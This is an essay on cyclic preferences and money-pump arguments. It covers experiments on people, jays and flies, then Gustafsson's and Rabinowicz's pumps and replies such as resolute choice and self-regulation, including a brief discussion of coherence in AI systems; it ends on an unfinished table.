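People can evidently rank violations of different moral principles, even though they often say that moral values have no common measure. In 2025 Regenwetter and colleagues asked people which of two wrongs was worse, using violations of seven principles such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The human judgments were transitive, according to Wasson and colleagues, who have since put similar questions to language models. Most people ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

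### Bees, jays and flies

Animal experiments have usually traded off the amount of food against the difficulty of getting it. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir reported that some honeybees made cyclic choices among artificial flowers that differed in the amount and depth of their nectar. Regenwetter and colleagues object that he looked for one particular cycle and tested each pair of flowers separately. Both practices raise the chance of a false positive.

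Thomas Waite's experiment on gray jays, published in 2001, is stronger evidence. Waite offered 12 of these birds, which store food for the winter, one raisin 28 centimetres inside a tube, two raisins at 42 centimetres, or three at 56. The birds tended to prefer one raisin to two and two to three, since each extra raisin meant going further into the tube. But they did not prefer one raisin to three, and some chose the three.

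Regenwetter and colleagues also criticised Waite's statistics, but when they ran their own mixture test on his data, four of the 12 birds failed it. If every bird had been switching between rankings, four or more would fail by chance in only about one in 450 such experiments. The birds' failure rate was higher than the rate they found in any human experiment with enough repetitions per person. This still doesn't prove that the birds had cyclic preferences, because a bird with one ranking could fail the test if it made more mistakes on one comparison than on the others.

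Other species have chosen transitively. In 2017 Devin Arbuthnott and colleagues gave male fruit flies a choice between females from different inbred lines. The males' choices put the lines in a single order, and males had more offspring by following it. François-Xavier Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues found in 2013 that female convict cichlids, a small freshwater fish, also chose mates transitively. The fly result describes a population, which can have a clear overall order even if some of its members don't.

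### When the options are a clue

The jays' cycle, if it is real, may not be a defect that natural selection should have removed. The biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in 2014 that an animal that takes in food as fast as possible can violate transitivity, because the food in front of it now is a clue to what it will find next.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how. A forager meets two kinds of food, eats one, and then goes on searching. Food A gives 4 units of energy and takes one minute to eat, B gives 6 and takes two minutes, and C gives 8 and takes three. B grows only in rich places, where each minute of further searching brings in 3 units. If the forager sees A and C without B, it is in a poor place, where a minute brings in only 1 unit. Over three minutes it can expect the following:

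| On offer | Place | Quicker food | Slower food | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Rich | A: 4 + (2 × 3) = 10 | B: 6 + (1 × 3) = 9 | A |
| B or C | Rich | B: 6 + (1 × 3) = 9 | C: 8 | B |
| A or C | Poor | A: 4 + (2 × 1) = 6 | C: 8 | C |

The forager chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and each choice is right. Time is valuable when B is available, so quick food is best then, but the forager has little reason to hurry when B is missing.

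The forager's preferences are not cyclic, however. It always prefers more energy to less, and eating A in a rich place (10 units in all) is a different outcome from eating A in a poor one (6 units). An experimenter could confirm this by offering A and C in a place the forager already knows is rich. It would take A, and the cycle would disappear, whereas a forager with truly cyclic preferences would still choose C. The forager is not exploitable either. Someone could mislead it by planting B in a poor place, but that would be deception rather than exploitation of its preferences.

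Houston, McNamara and Mark Steer had described a related mechanism in 2007. An animal's best choice can depend on its energy reserves, and if it expects today's options to be there tomorrow, each pair of options implies a different future. In both cases, the apparent cycle arises because the description of the options omits details that affect which one is best. We can't tell from choice rates whether the same is true of the jays. To test this, an experimenter would have to change what the birds expect to find next without changing the raisins.

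Games can make cyclic choice pay for a similar reason. Poddiakov discusses four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron designed:

- Die A has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0.
- Die B has the faces 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3.
- Die C has the faces 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2.
- Die D has the faces 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1.

Die A beats die B two times in three, and so does B against C, C against D, and D against A. If a player picks one of two dice, her opponent takes the other, and the higher roll wins, her best choices form a cycle. Poddiakov concludes that transitivity is not a general requirement of rational choice, and points out that players who look for the best die will lose money. But the player's preferences are over bets, and "A against B" is a better bet than "A against D". She can rank all of these bets by her chance of winning, so her preferences among them need not be cyclic. This explanation doesn't cover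 the students in Birnbaum's experiment, who stood to win whatever their chosen gamble paid and gained nothing by beating the gamble they had turned down.

### Has anyone been pumped?

If some people do have cyclic preferences, someone might be making money from them. The opening post of *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes months of looking for a clear case without finding one. Another contributor suggested an acquaintance who kept buying game consoles, selling them at a loss when he couldn't pay the rent, and buying another a few months later. Other possible cases raised in the discussion were habitual gamblers and workers who take out an expensive loan against their wages every month for years.

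These people lose money repeatedly, but none of them clearly has cyclic preferences. The man with the consoles prefers a console to cash when the rent is far off and cash to a console when it is due. That could be impatience or bad budgeting. The gambler may be paying for excitement. The borrower gets his money two weeks early each time and may think that is worth the fee. Their preferences would be cyclic only if they got nothing they valued from the repeated trades.

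Many people choose a fairly safe bet over a long shot, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $6, exchange it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $4. She agrees to every trade and ends up $2 poorer, with neither bet. The economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that they had put volunteers through trades like these. Within a few rounds, most of the volunteers had stopped making the choices that cost them money.

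Even these people may not have had cyclic preferences. Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman estimated in the same year that only about a tenth of such reversals came from intransitivity. Most arose because people set too high a price on the long shot. Waite's jays only had to pick a tube. To exploit a jay, Waite would have had to let it take a raisin and then get it to give up some food to make a swap.

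The volunteers' quick recovery fits one of the explanations in the thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, that people change their preferences once they notice the losses. Finding a cycle in a stranger's preferences also takes effort, and the profit lasts only until the stranger notices. The thread gives the example of penny auctions, in which bidders pay a fee for every bid whether or not they win. These auctions aren't true money pumps, but they did take money from the same people repeatedly, until customers gradually worked out what was happening and left.

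## How does a money pump exploit an agent with cyclic preferences?

The volunteers who lost money on their bets soon changed how they chose. The money pump argument is about whether cyclic preferences would cost an agent money if it kept them, even if it knew every offer in advance.

The story of the academic with three contracts predates Gustafsson's book. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes told it about a Mr. S., whose department head knows his preferences. The department head lets Mr. S. trade the assistant professorship for the associate one for $25, then move up to the full professorship for another $25. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head calls him back, having just realised that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor. Davidson and colleagues credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their main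 objection to Mr. S.'s preferences was that whichever job he chose, he would prefer another. Later writers made the trades into a separate argument, which was known as the "money pump" by 1965.

### Three trades and a lost dollar

The standard version needs only one payment. Mr. S. starts with A, the full professorship at $5,000. The department head makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as Mr. S. refuses one:

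1. Swap A for C, the assistant professorship at $6,000.
2. Swap C for B, the associate professorship at $5,500.
3. Swap B for A−, which is A minus one dollar.

Mr. S. prefers C to A and B to C. He also prefers A− to B, because a difference of $501 still doesn't make up for a step down in rank. If he chooses myopically, judging each offer as if it were the only one, he accepts all three. He ends up with his original job and a dollar less, although he could have kept the dollar by refusing the first offer.

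The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees where the trades lead can stop trading. The department head can't avoid this objection by keeping the later offers secret, since deception doesn't count as exploitation. Mr. S. knows the whole series of offers in advance, so he can use backward induction, working out what he would do at the last offer, then at the one before, and so on back to the first.

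| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: B for A− | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: C for B | A−, since he would accept the third offer | C | Refuse |
| First: A for C | C, since he would refuse the second offer | A | Accept |

Mr. S. makes one trade, pays nothing, and stops at C, which he prefers to the job he started with. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that looking ahead stops standard pumps of any length. If an agent correctly predicts where its first trade will lead, it makes that trade only when it prefers the result to what it already has.

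### An exploiter who repeats his offers

In 1997, Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on agents with cyclic preferences who look ahead. Many philosophers have concluded that foresight protects such agents, and Rabinowicz himself argued this in 1995. In the 1997 version, the department head is a persistent exploiter who responds to a refusal by making Mr. S. the same offer in the next round. There are three rounds whatever Mr. S. does.

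The job Mr. S. ends up with now depends only on how many offers he accepts. He keeps A if he accepts none, and gets C if he accepts one, B if he accepts two, and A− if he accepts all three. In the last round he will accept whatever the department head offers, because he prefers it to what he holds and no more offers will follow. He knows this in the second round. If he holds C then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. If he still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. He prefers the result of accepting in both cases. So in the first round he can expect to accept both later offers, which means that accepting the first offer leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. He prefers A−, so he makes all three trades and loses his dollar.

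Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with any number of rounds and a cycle of any length, as long as the payments never grow large enough to reverse one of the agent's preferences.

The pump's weak point is that it relies on Mr. S. trusting himself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice, and Gustafsson shows how it can fail without this trust. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C. He also expects that if he refused the first offer, he would accept the next two and get B. He prefers B to C, so he should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would therefore be a mistake, and he predicts foolish refusals only after that mistake, so he can still believe that he will act rationally as long as he makes no mistake.

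Rabinowicz suggested that in a short series an agent could dismiss an earlier mistake as a one-off. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty replies that this works only for agents who are already confident in their own rationality. He adds that two one-off mistakes in a row would be an unlikely coincidence.

Dougherty's own pump doesn't require the agent to predict its later choices. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, such as pints of three flavours of ice cream. It can swap an A for a C, a C for a B, and a B for an A, paying a small sum along the way. Each swap gives the agent a pint it prefers to the one it gives up, whatever it does about the other two swaps. After all three, it has one pint of each flavour again but less money. The pump works only if the agent's preference between two flavours doesn't depend on how many pints it has, and accepting one swap doesn't affect what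 it does about the others. It also wouldn't work on Mr. S., who can hold only one job at a time.

### Paying before the trades begin

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoided the problem by putting the payment first. Mr. S. starts with A again. This time, accepting an offer ends the series and refusing it brings the next one:

1. Pay one dollar to keep A, with no further offers.
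2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If he refuses all three, he keeps A for free. Backward induction again starts from the last offer.

| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: A for B | B | C, since he would accept the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay a dollar to keep A | A− | B, since he would accept the second offer | Accept |

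Mr. S. pays the dollar at once, although nobody has threatened to take his job away. He knows that if he kept the dollar, he would later swap the full professorship for the associate one, and he would rather lose a dollar than do that. Planning to refuse the second offer as well doesn't help him, because he would then accept the third and become an assistant professor, which he likes less than being an associate professor.

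Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so Mr. S. never has to rely on what he would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that he stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, for as long as he has made no irrational choice. Their proof works by contradiction:

- Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Mr. S. then reaches the second offer with his rationality and his trust in it intact.
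- Suppose it is also rational to refuse the second offer. He then reaches the third in the same condition and takes C. But he would have foreseen this at the second offer, and he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer was not rational after all. He would take B.
- He would have foreseen that at the first offer, and he prefers A− to B. So refusing the first offer is not rational either.

In the upfront pump, accepting the first offer leads directly to A−, so Mr. S. has no later choices that he might expect to get wrong, unlike in the repeated-offer pump.

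The proof shows only that refusing to pay is irrational, and doesn't rule out that paying is irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that paying is clearly rational for someone who expects to end up with B otherwise.

### Longer cycles and larger sums

The upfront pump also works on longer cycles. Suppose an agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and so on down to Xₙ, but prefers Xₙ to X₁. It starts with X₁, and the exploiter invites it to pay a dollar to keep it. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers to swap X₁ for X₂, then for X₃, and so on up to Xₙ. At the last offer, the agent would accept Xₙ. At the offer before that, it would accept Xₙ₋₁, because it prefers Xₙ₋₁ to Xₙ. By the same reasoning, it would accept X₂ at the first swap, so it pays the dollar to keep X₁ instead.

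Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a pump that takes more than a million dollars in one payment. It cycles through the three options again and again, and each offer costs one cent less than the one before. The last three offers are A minus three cents, B minus two cents and C minus one cent. The first, just over 100 million offers before the last, is A minus $1,000,000.02. The agent would take C minus one cent over keeping A, B minus two cents over C minus one cent, and A minus three cents over B minus two cents. Each step back adds a cent to what it would pay, so at the first offer it pays $1,000,000.02 to keep what it already has.

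A money pump can extract a large sum only if the agent keeps preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, at a cent more for the preferred option, however much it has already paid. Mr. S. would surely stop caring about his rank long before he owed a million dollars. An exploiter can take only as much as the agent can lose before its preferences stop being cyclic. Gustafsson's argument doesn't require a large loss, because in his view a single knowing payment of any size shows that something is wrong with the preferences.

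### What the argument takes for granted

The argument combines backward induction with four other premises:

1. If an agent prefers one option to another, it would still prefer it at some small cost.
2. Only the outcomes an agent can still reach should affect its choice. Decision theorists call this decision-tree separability.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
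4. If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

An agent could try to escape by never paying for anything, but if its preference for A over B isn't worth even a cent, it is hard to see what the preference amounts to. A harder case is an agent that cares about money only in whole cents and prefers A to B by less than a cent's worth. Gustafsson proposes charging such an agent a small chance of losing a cent, so the exploiter profits only some of the time but still risks nothing. The exploiter also has to take something the agent values, which need not be money, because someone who doesn't care about money isn't irrational to give it away.

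The upfront pump relies heavily on decision-tree separability, the assumption that when Mr. S. reaches the last offer, he should choose between A and C as he would if someone had offered him only those two jobs, with no earlier offers. If he could instead stick to a plan of refusing every offer, he would keep both A and his dollar. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could do that.

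The claim that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept needs qualifying, because paying is sensible for Mr. S. He would like to keep A for free, but he can't rely on his later self to refuse the other offers. Gustafsson accepts this, and criticises Mr. S.'s preferences rather than the payment, because they make his later self unreliable.

Rabinowicz, who invented the first pump that works on agents with foresight, doubts that exploitability proves irrationality. He compares an agent with cyclic preferences to a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. An exploiter can get the wife to swap A for C, the husband to swap C for B, and the wife to pay to swap B for A. The couple lose money although neither spouse is irrational. Rabinowicz thinks a person whose choices are poorly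 coordinated over time may be in the same position.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the husband and wife disagree about B and C, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences at every stage. At the first offer he already prefers B to C and C to A, so he approves of each choice his later self would make between two outcomes. The philosopher Brian Hedden compared exploited agents to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each choose sensibly end up with a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson makes a similar objection to this comparison, which is that the two players want different things.

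Rabinowicz has another reason for doubt, which this reply does not address. He thinks we should judge preferences by their grounds as well as their consequences. If Mr. S. has good grounds for each of his three preferences, the bad result of combining them may not be enough to condemn them. Inventing better pumps can't settle this question, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left open in their joint paper.

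Johanna Thoma has objected that arguments like Gustafsson's rely on two standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should get what it prefers among the outcomes still open to it, while criticising the series of choices as a whole makes sense if the agent should get what it preferred among the outcomes open at the start. Gustafsson sees no reason to choose between these standards, because they never conflict for an expected utility maximiser. But someone who doubts that rational agents must maximise expected utility could take the conflict as a reason to give up one standard.

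All the pumps also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. In 1993 several philosophers, including Sven Ove Hansson and Robert Nozick, objected that an agent may change its preferences. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, the argument against them has succeeded.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

Mr. S. might say that he prefers A− to B in general, but not when he could have kept A for free. He would then be distinguishing two outcomes, "A−" and "A−, after being pumped". If he prefers B to the second, he will refuse to pay the dollar.

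Redescriptions like this are as old as the money-pump argument. Davidson and colleagues suggested that if someone's view of an option changes over time, we can treat the option today and the option tomorrow as two alternatives. Levy (2014) explains in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that if redescription were unlimited, the requirement to avoid cycles would rule nothing out. Under Gustafsson's limit on redescription, whether a redescription like this is allowed depends on whether it can be rational to care about having been pumped.

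Gustafsson argues that it is not. By the time Mr. S. reaches the third offer of the standard pump, he has already given up A. His chance to keep it for free is a sunk cost, and caring about it would be like finishing a bad meal because he had paid for it. The upfront pump is more difficult, since at the first offer he hasn't given up anything yet. Gustafsson answers that Mr. S. knows he will swap A for B if he refuses to pay, so he should regard his free A as already lost.

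That answer is less convincing than the one about sunk costs. Only his own later choices stop Mr. S. from keeping A, and many people would find being taken advantage of even worse if they could see it coming. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what an agent may rationally care about goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

Even if Mr. S. cares about being pumped, that doesn't help him much. He refuses to pay the dollar, and at the second offer he swaps the full professorship for the associate one, just as he predicted. He has avoided exploitation, but he now has a job he likes less than the one he started with, even if keeping that one had left him a dollar poorer.

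Describing options finely causes another difficulty, because some pairs of options can never be offered together. Suppose someone would rather stay at home than visit Rome, but thinks it cowardly to stay at home when they could go mountaineering. Suppose they also prefer mountaineering to the option "staying at home when Rome is the only alternative". Nobody can offer them that choice, because if mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative. Gustafsson replies that they may rationally care about cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives. Someone could in principle offer them a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward, and the pump needs only that choice.

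### Possible situations and likely ones

The last premise, which rests on Gustafsson's view that nobody is rational by luck, lets him use situations that are very unlikely to arise, but critics can use such situations too. Suppose an agent holds A and prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers to exchange A for A plus one dollar, then for A plus two dollars, and so on without end. Each offer seems worth accepting, and the agent can stop at any point and keep its winnings. But if it accepts every offer, it must return all its winnings and pay a dollar, which leaves it with A−. Preferring more money to less is ordinary, so the argument seems to prove that everyone is irrational.

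Gustafsson replies that foresight protects this agent. If rationality required it to accept every offer, it would foresee at the first one that it would end up with A−, and would have to refuse. So rationality cannot require it to accept them all. He only sketches an alternative, which is to keep A, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. That means turning down free money, which is why he counts paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a sure gain. His sketch may not satisfy everyone, but the pumps against cyclic preferences don't depend on it, since each has a last offer.

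The money-pump argument does not depend on how likely exploitation is, so it does not measure how much harm cyclic preferences do. Gustafsson gives this answer to Derek Parfit, who objected that cyclic preferences might also have good effects.

An exploiter in the real world needs more than knowledge of the cycle and control of the offers. To use the upfront pump, the department head must also convince Mr. S. that he would really make the later offers. If Mr. S. refuses to pay, the department head gets no dollar and may have to hand over one of the other two jobs. He also needs to know how Mr. S. makes decisions:

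| Pump | Mr. S. judges each offer by itself | Mr. S. uses backward induction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ends with A− | Ends with C |
| Repeated offers | Ends with A− | Ends with A− |
| Upfront | Ends with C | Ends with A− |

In the upfront pump, a myopic Mr. S. doesn't pay, because he sees no point in paying for a job he already has. He then refuses B, because he prefers A, and accepts C, which he prefers to A, so he ends up with a better job by his own lights and keeps his dollar. A more far-sighted Mr. S. pays. The repeated-offer pump exploits both, but the far-sighted one only if he trusts himself to choose rationally after a mistake.

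## Can a cyclic agent avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan or remembering its past choices?

Mr. S. pays a dollar in the upfront pump because he expects to accept a later offer. Suppose he instead decides beforehand to refuse everything, and keeps to that decision. He refuses to pay the dollar and to swap A for B, which he wouldn't want to do anyway because he prefers A. When the department head offers him C for A, he would like to accept but still refuses. He leaves with the full professorship and his dollar.

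Only the last refusal goes against his preference between two jobs, and his reason for the earlier refusals depends on it. If he can count on himself to turn down C, refusing the earlier offers leads to A, and he has no reason to pay.

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea, known as resolute choice, in 1985 and 1990. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute.

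A plan protects an agent only if the agent sticks to it. Gustafsson describes a "naive" agent that picks a plan with an acceptable result and starts on it without considering whether it will follow through. In the standard pump, a naive Mr. S. might plan to get B. He accepts the first two offers and gets it. Then the department head offers him A−, which he prefers to B, so he abandons the plan and loses his dollar.

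To escape exploitation, Mr. S. only needs a plan that avoids A−. It doesn't have to be the best plan, and none of A, B and C is best for him anyway. In the upfront pump, he could also plan to refuse the first two offers and accept the third, which gets him C. Even this plan takes some resolve, because at the second offer he would rather have B than the C he would get by sticking to it.

### Why turn down the better job?

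Defenders of resolute choice have to explain how someone who prefers C to A could sensibly refuse C. Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to the money-pump argument.

On the simplest account, Mr. S. acts against his preference. The philosopher David Gauthier defended doing this because Mr. S. does better with the plan, which gets him A, than without it, when he would have paid and ended up with A−. Gustafsson replies that A− is no longer available at the third offer. Mr. S. is choosing between A and C, and he prefers C, all things considered. If keeping the plan mattered to him, that preference would already reflect it.

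Gustafsson thinks that at the third offer Mr. S. should compare the two jobs still available, while Gauthier thinks he should compare two ways of going through the whole series. Decision-tree separability would settle the disagreement in Gustafsson's favour, but Gauthier rejects that assumption.

The defenders' case looks better in an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers the next setting and the money. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. His preferences are cyclic, and if he makes each week's choice on its own, he ends up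 in agony.

Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and stopping there, even though one more step will still look better then. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that every step up satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but argues that some steps can still be wrong because they fail a further requirement.

Gustafsson answers that the man's preferences are irrational to begin with. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who already has such preferences decide when to stop. Quinn's advice does, and a person could follow it while agreeing with Gustafsson that the preferences are irrational.

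### Removing the temptation

On the other accounts, Mr. S. doesn't have to act against his preferences. In McClennen's early work, adopting a plan changes what the agent prefers. Once Mr. S. has decided to refuse every trade, he prefers A to C, so he isn't tempted to trade. Gustafsson counts this, like any change of preferences, as a success for the money-pump argument.

On another account, adopting the plan makes Mr. S. unable to depart from it, just as Odysseus couldn't steer towards the Sirens once his sailors had tied him to the mast. Gustafsson objects that people who make plans can usually still break them. And if Mr. S. can't accept the later offers, he isn't facing the original pump, where he can accept them.

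Gustafsson raises another objection to both accounts. Changing one's preferences or binding oneself in advance is an extra option at the start, and it might cost money. If it cost Mr. S. two dollars, he would do better to pay the department head one dollar.

McClennen's later work suggests that a resolute agent cares about keeping its plans. At the third offer, Mr. S. would be choosing between "A, having kept my plan" and "C, having broken it", and he might well prefer the first. Gustafsson questions why he should, since any reasons he had for making the plan no longer apply, and he preferred C to A even when he made it. This resembles Gustafsson's sunk-cost objection to caring about having been pumped.

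The economist Mark Machina offered an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. The coin comes up for Abigail. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although Benjamin could have won it a moment ago. Gustafsson agrees that her preference is reasonable but explains it by fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one, so the mother needn't care about what might have happened.

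It isn't obvious why having kept one's plan couldn't be part of an outcome in the same way. Gustafsson would say that fairness is worth caring about for its own sake and an old plan is not, which is a judgement about values. But even if it is reasonable for Mr. S. to care about his plans, his preferences are still cyclic. When he has no plan and someone offers him only two of the jobs at a time, he chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

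In the sixth, more modest account, the agent keeps its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help Mr. S., who prefers C at the third offer, but it could help an agent with a preferential gap between the two options.

### Avoiding endings one would never choose

*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) proposes a less demanding rule than resolute choice, called self-regulation. Before each choice, the agent considers the results of all the plans still open to it and asks which it would pick if offered them all at once. It then avoids, if it can, any step that might lead to a result it would not have picked.

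At the start of the upfront pump, the possible results are A, A−, B and C. Mr. S. would never pick A−, because he prefers A to it, and he also prefers A to B, the only result that A− beats. He could pick any of the other three, because each beats a result that the other two don't. Self-regulation therefore forbids him to pay the dollar. After that it forbids nothing. If he then uses backward induction, he takes B at the second offer, because he knows he would otherwise take C at the third. In the repeated-offer pump, self-regulation makes him refuse the first offer, and he again ends up with B.

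Mr. S. has escaped exploitation, but he prefers A− to B, so by his own standards he would have done better to pay. Gustafsson's main objection is based on this. At the first offer, Mr. S. can see that refusing leads to B, so the argument that refusing is irrational applies to him as much as to anyone else.

Gustafsson reports two replies from Ahmed. The first is that self-regulating agents with cyclic preferences avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking only whether the preferences are rational. But it is highly relevant to whether such agents are exploitable, and Ahmed is right that the upfront pump doesn't exploit them. Ahmed's second reply is that an agent should take into account what it will do later and choose an option that leads to a result it would have picked from the full list. Gustafsson objects that this practically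 restates self-regulation, so it can't be used to defend it.

Can an exploiter get round the rule? John Cantwell devised a pump in which every route ends badly. Mr. S. first picks one of three further choices:

- A− or B
- B− or C
- C− or A

Mr. S. prefers the first option in each pair, so he pays a dollar whichever pair he faces, although he could have had the same job for free by another route. Self-regulation doesn't prevent this, because it forbids a bad ending only when the agent can avoid it. But as Ahmed pointed out, the exploiter can't be sure of getting a dollar for nothing. If Mr. S. starts with A and ends with C−, he has paid a dollar for a job he prefers to A, and the exploiter has given up that job.

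Gustafsson avoids this problem with a lottery. Mr. S. now starts with a ticket that gives him job A, B or C with equal probability. The department head offers to make no further offers if Mr. S. pays one dollar, in which case he keeps whichever job the ticket gives him. If Mr. S. refuses, they draw the job, and the department head offers him a swap for two dollars.

| Job drawn | If he refuses both offers | If he pays at once | If he refuses to pay, then swaps |
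|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A minus $1 | C minus $2 |
| B | B | B minus $1 | A minus $2 |
| C | C | C minus $1 | B minus $2 |

Mr. S. will accept the swap whatever job he draws, assuming that two dollars is too little to reverse any of his preferences. Before the draw, then, refusing to pay leaves him with the same chance of each job as he had at the start but costs him two dollars, while paying at once costs only one. He would rather keep his ticket for free, but his own later choices rule that out. Since he can't avoid a bad outcome, self-regulation forbids neither option, and he pays the dollar.

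This pump assumes that Mr. S. compares lotteries by their chances of each result. If he compared them draw by draw, he would see that he prefers C minus $2 to A minus $1, and likewise in the other two rows. He would then refuse to pay one dollar but pay two after the draw. A resolute Mr. S. does better than he would in either case, because he can refuse both offers and keep whatever job he draws.

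### Building the plan into a machine

Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice are mostly about whether it is rational, and a machine can follow a policy whether or not philosophers approve of it. One such policy, for an agent that knows the whole series of offers, has four steps:

1. List the result of every possible combination of acceptances and refusals.
2. Cross out any result that is a soured version of what the agent would have if it refused everything.
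3. Pick one of the remaining results and store the choices that lead to it.
4. Make those choices, even where the agent would otherwise prefer something else.

Refusing everything always survives the second step, so there is always at least one plan to follow. No one can exploit a machine that follows this policy, because exploitation means ending up with a soured version of what it could have kept for free. The policy works for cycles of any length, and for the lottery pump if the machine treats "the same chances for two dollars less" as a soured version of the ticket. The machine only has to recognise soured results, not rank all of them.

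Gustafsson's point about the price of committing oneself has less force for a machine. Mr. S. might have to pay to change his preferences after he meets the department head, but a machine can be built with the policy already in place. Gustafsson could still object that such a machine isn't free to accept the later offers, and so never faces the pump he described, but for the machine's owner that is as good as escaping it.

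A proof about rationality can't settle whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, because that is a question about engineering. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* adds that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that could be false. Separability is one such assumption.

The policy relies on knowing the offers in advance, but a real trader might reveal them one at a time. A machine that took each offer to be the last would swap A for C, C for B and B for A−. This isn't exploitation in the strict sense, because the machine didn't know what was coming, but its owner would still have lost a dollar. The machine could avoid this loss if it also remembered its past options and refused a worse version of any it had given up. It would then turn down A− and stop at B.

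Separability says that Mr. S.'s memories of past offers should make no difference to his choice once he knows which outcomes he can still reach. It doesn't assume that he has no memory, and he may remember every offer. A designer who wants a machine to act on its record of past offers has to reject separability. Building such a machine requires only some storage and a line of code that consults the record.

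### Is there still a cycle?

A machine may have cyclic preferences even if it never goes round the loop, because an agent doesn't always move to a state it prefers. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that people misread diagrams in which an arrow runs from each state of the world to any state the agent prefers. Readers tend to assume that the agent will always move along the arrows. But an agent that plans, and wants to get from A to C, will go through B if that is the only route, even if it likes B less than A.

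The post applies this to money pumps. Suppose an agent starts with A and $10 and pays a dollar for each of three trades. It ends up with A and $7, and has no way to get the $3 back. If it cares about money, it can see that making all three trades will leave it worse off, so it won't make them all. The post therefore attributes the loss to the assumption that the agent can't plan, not to the cycle.

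That is true of the standard pump but not of the upfront pump, where Mr. S. pays because he looks ahead and would keep his dollar if he were myopic. The post assumes that an agent that finds a good path can follow it. An expected utility maximiser can, because a plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. An agent with cyclic preferences may want to leave the path halfway, so it also needs a way to stick to its plan. In a note, the post concedes that cycles may leave a planner without a clear goal, and suggests that this could be the real reason to avoid them.

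The post also considers redrawing the arrows to match what the agent does after planning, which removes the cycle from the diagram. But the arrows then depend on which moves are possible, so they no longer show what the agent would like if it could have anything.

A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* replied that preferences should, strictly speaking, be about whole histories of the world. Someone who goes from A to B to C and back, and pays each time, may like that kind of history. For example, a couple who move to the coast every summer and back to the city every autumn pay for two moves a year and end up where they began, but nobody thinks they have been cheated.

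Like any unlimited redescription, defining preferences over complete histories makes every agent consistent if taken far enough. Suppose we describe each history so fully that it includes all the offers the agent received, so that each history belongs to only one series of offers. If we then assign 1 to every history the agent's policy could produce and 0 to all the others, the agent maximises this utility function whatever its policy is. This works as well for the myopic Mr. S., who loses his dollar, as for the resolute machine. So we can't tell whether an agent is exploitable from the fact that it has consistent preferences over complete histories.

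A more informative question is whether the agent's choices among jobs and sums of money fit a single ranking. In a series of choices that it foresees, a resolute agent that ends up with A behaves just like an agent that ranks A first, so an observer who saw only that series would find no sign of a cycle. To find one, the observer would have to offer the agent two jobs at a time, on separate occasions that the agent doesn't treat as parts of one series. Such occasions become rarer as the agent plans more of its future as a whole. If it planned its entire life at once, its cycle would show only in the different plans it would have made if it had had different options.

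The table below compares four kinds of agent with the same cyclic preferences. The self-regulating agent uses backward induction wherever its rule allows, and the resolute agent has planned to refuse every offer.

| Agent | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump | Lottery pump | Where the cycle still shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
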